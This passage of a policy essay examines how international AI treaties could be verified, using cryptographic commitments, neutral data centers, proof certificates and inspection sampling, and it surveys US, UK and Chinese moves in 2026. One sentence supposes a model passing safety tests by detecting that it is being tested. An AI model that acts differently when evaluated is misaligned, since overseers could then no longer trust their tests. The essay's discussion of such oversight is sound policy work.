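A country could also request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the treaty's council must approve the inspection unanimously, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services, and would probably treat the refusal as a bad sign.

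If a country kept breaking the rules, others could impose sanctions. As a last resort, the agreement would allow cyberattacks or military strikes on the country's AI hardware.

### The Oxford report

In July 2025 Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, examined whether countries could check one another's compliance with various AI agreements. Their report, led from the University of Oxford, has three main findings:

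- Countries could monitor many kinds of agreement without speculative new technology. For rules about what data centers compute, they can't do so yet, but probably could after a few years of serious work.
- Detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive uses, especially weapons, would be very hard to monitor.
- Governments can make later agreements easier by starting research and planning now.

Harack and colleagues deliberately made four pessimistic assumptions: developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, algorithms may improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover that work too. A monitoring system that copes with all this should also work if the situation is better. But they stress that nothing will happen without political will.

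The hardest problem is to check what a data center is doing without learning its secrets. Their proposed solution uses a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters calculated from a much larger file. Nobody can practically find a different file that gives the same string, or work out the file from the string. The method has four steps:

1. A device in the data center calculates commitments for the data it handles, including a model's weights and code, and sends them to the inspecting country.
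2. The data center sends an encrypted copy of the data to a neutral data center, which both countries built and guard.
3. A computer there calculates the commitments again. If they match, the copy is genuine.
4. The computer runs agreed tests on the data, along with secret tests from the inspecting country, and reports only the results.

Some leading AI chips already have security features that could produce these commitments. Adding new features to chips would take years, and other countries would have trouble confirming that the chips contained no hidden functions. Harack and colleagues think developers could build separate devices to monitor network cables much sooner, perhaps within months, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how difficult or expensive it would be to install them on a large scale. They also want more research on whether the existing chip features can withstand very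 skilled attackers.

### Is the running system the one with the proof?

A proof requirement would fit this arrangement well. The neutral data center could quickly check the certificate and report only whether it was valid, so the developer wouldn't have to show its weights to a foreign government. The countries wouldn't have to trust each other's safety institutes, and a model couldn't pass by detecting that it was being tested.

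Inspectors would then have to confirm that the data center was running the same system. The certificate could include a commitment, a string computed from the weights and software, which inspectors would compare with one computed at the data center. If someone had changed a single weight, even in a harmless update, the two strings would differ.

This comparison works only where inspectors have installed their devices, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, have 1,280. An unproved frontier model could therefore run on a cluster too small to need monitoring under the MIRI agreement, although it could serve only a limited number of users.

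Slow cables wouldn't help either, because a data center with slow cables can still run any finished model, with or without a proof. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that nobody is using an old one dangerously. A treaty based on proofs restricts deployment, so it would give inspectors the harder job.

The delivery robots would raise another problem because the speed limiter runs on each robot's own processor. Inspectors could stop robots at random and examine their software, though no army would let foreign inspectors do this with its drones. If 5% of a large robot fleet had the wrong limiter, checking 60 robots would give inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided the owners couldn't replace the software first.

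Finally, inspectors would have to check the assumptions in Annex B for as long as the system was in use. If the proof assumed that a data center had only one outside connection, for example, a technician could make the proof irrelevant by plugging in a second cable.

A proof requirement would therefore add to compliance monitoring and replace very little of it. I think proofs fit best, among the existing drafts, in the MIRI agreement's list of exemptions. The technical body could exempt a narrow system, such as a controller for a factory robot, if its developer proved a useful safety property. The limits on training would still cover everything else.

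### Where governments stand

More people have publicly called for stopping superintelligence since these drafts appeared, but they don't ask for proofs either. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. A proof might help scientists reach that consensus, but they could also reach it without one, or reject a proof whose specification left out something important.

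In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a British member of Parliament, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced similar legislation. Bills from individual legislators seldom pass without support from the government or party leaders, and neither country's law would bind developers everywhere else.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. These evaluators would resemble the auditors in the MIRI agreement, except that the companies have accepted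 them voluntarily.

None of the three treaties could work as intended without the United States, and President Trump has refused to slow AI down. In late September he said the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported, and the Associated Press reported that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

His government has nevertheless agreed to talk to China. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two countries would hold their next exchange by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

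The two governments use different names for the talks. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling them a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calling them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, but in the MIRI agreement the term means an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A treaty banning "superintelligence" could therefore be read as covering today's chatbots or only AI that nobody has built.

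On November 10 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences.

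These plans overlap with small parts of the drafts. Miotti's treaty includes a hotline much like the incident channel. Shared testing methods would make it easier for American and Chinese institutes to accept each other's results under the conditional treaty. But Bessent described no limits on training or arrangement for either country to inspect the other's data centers.
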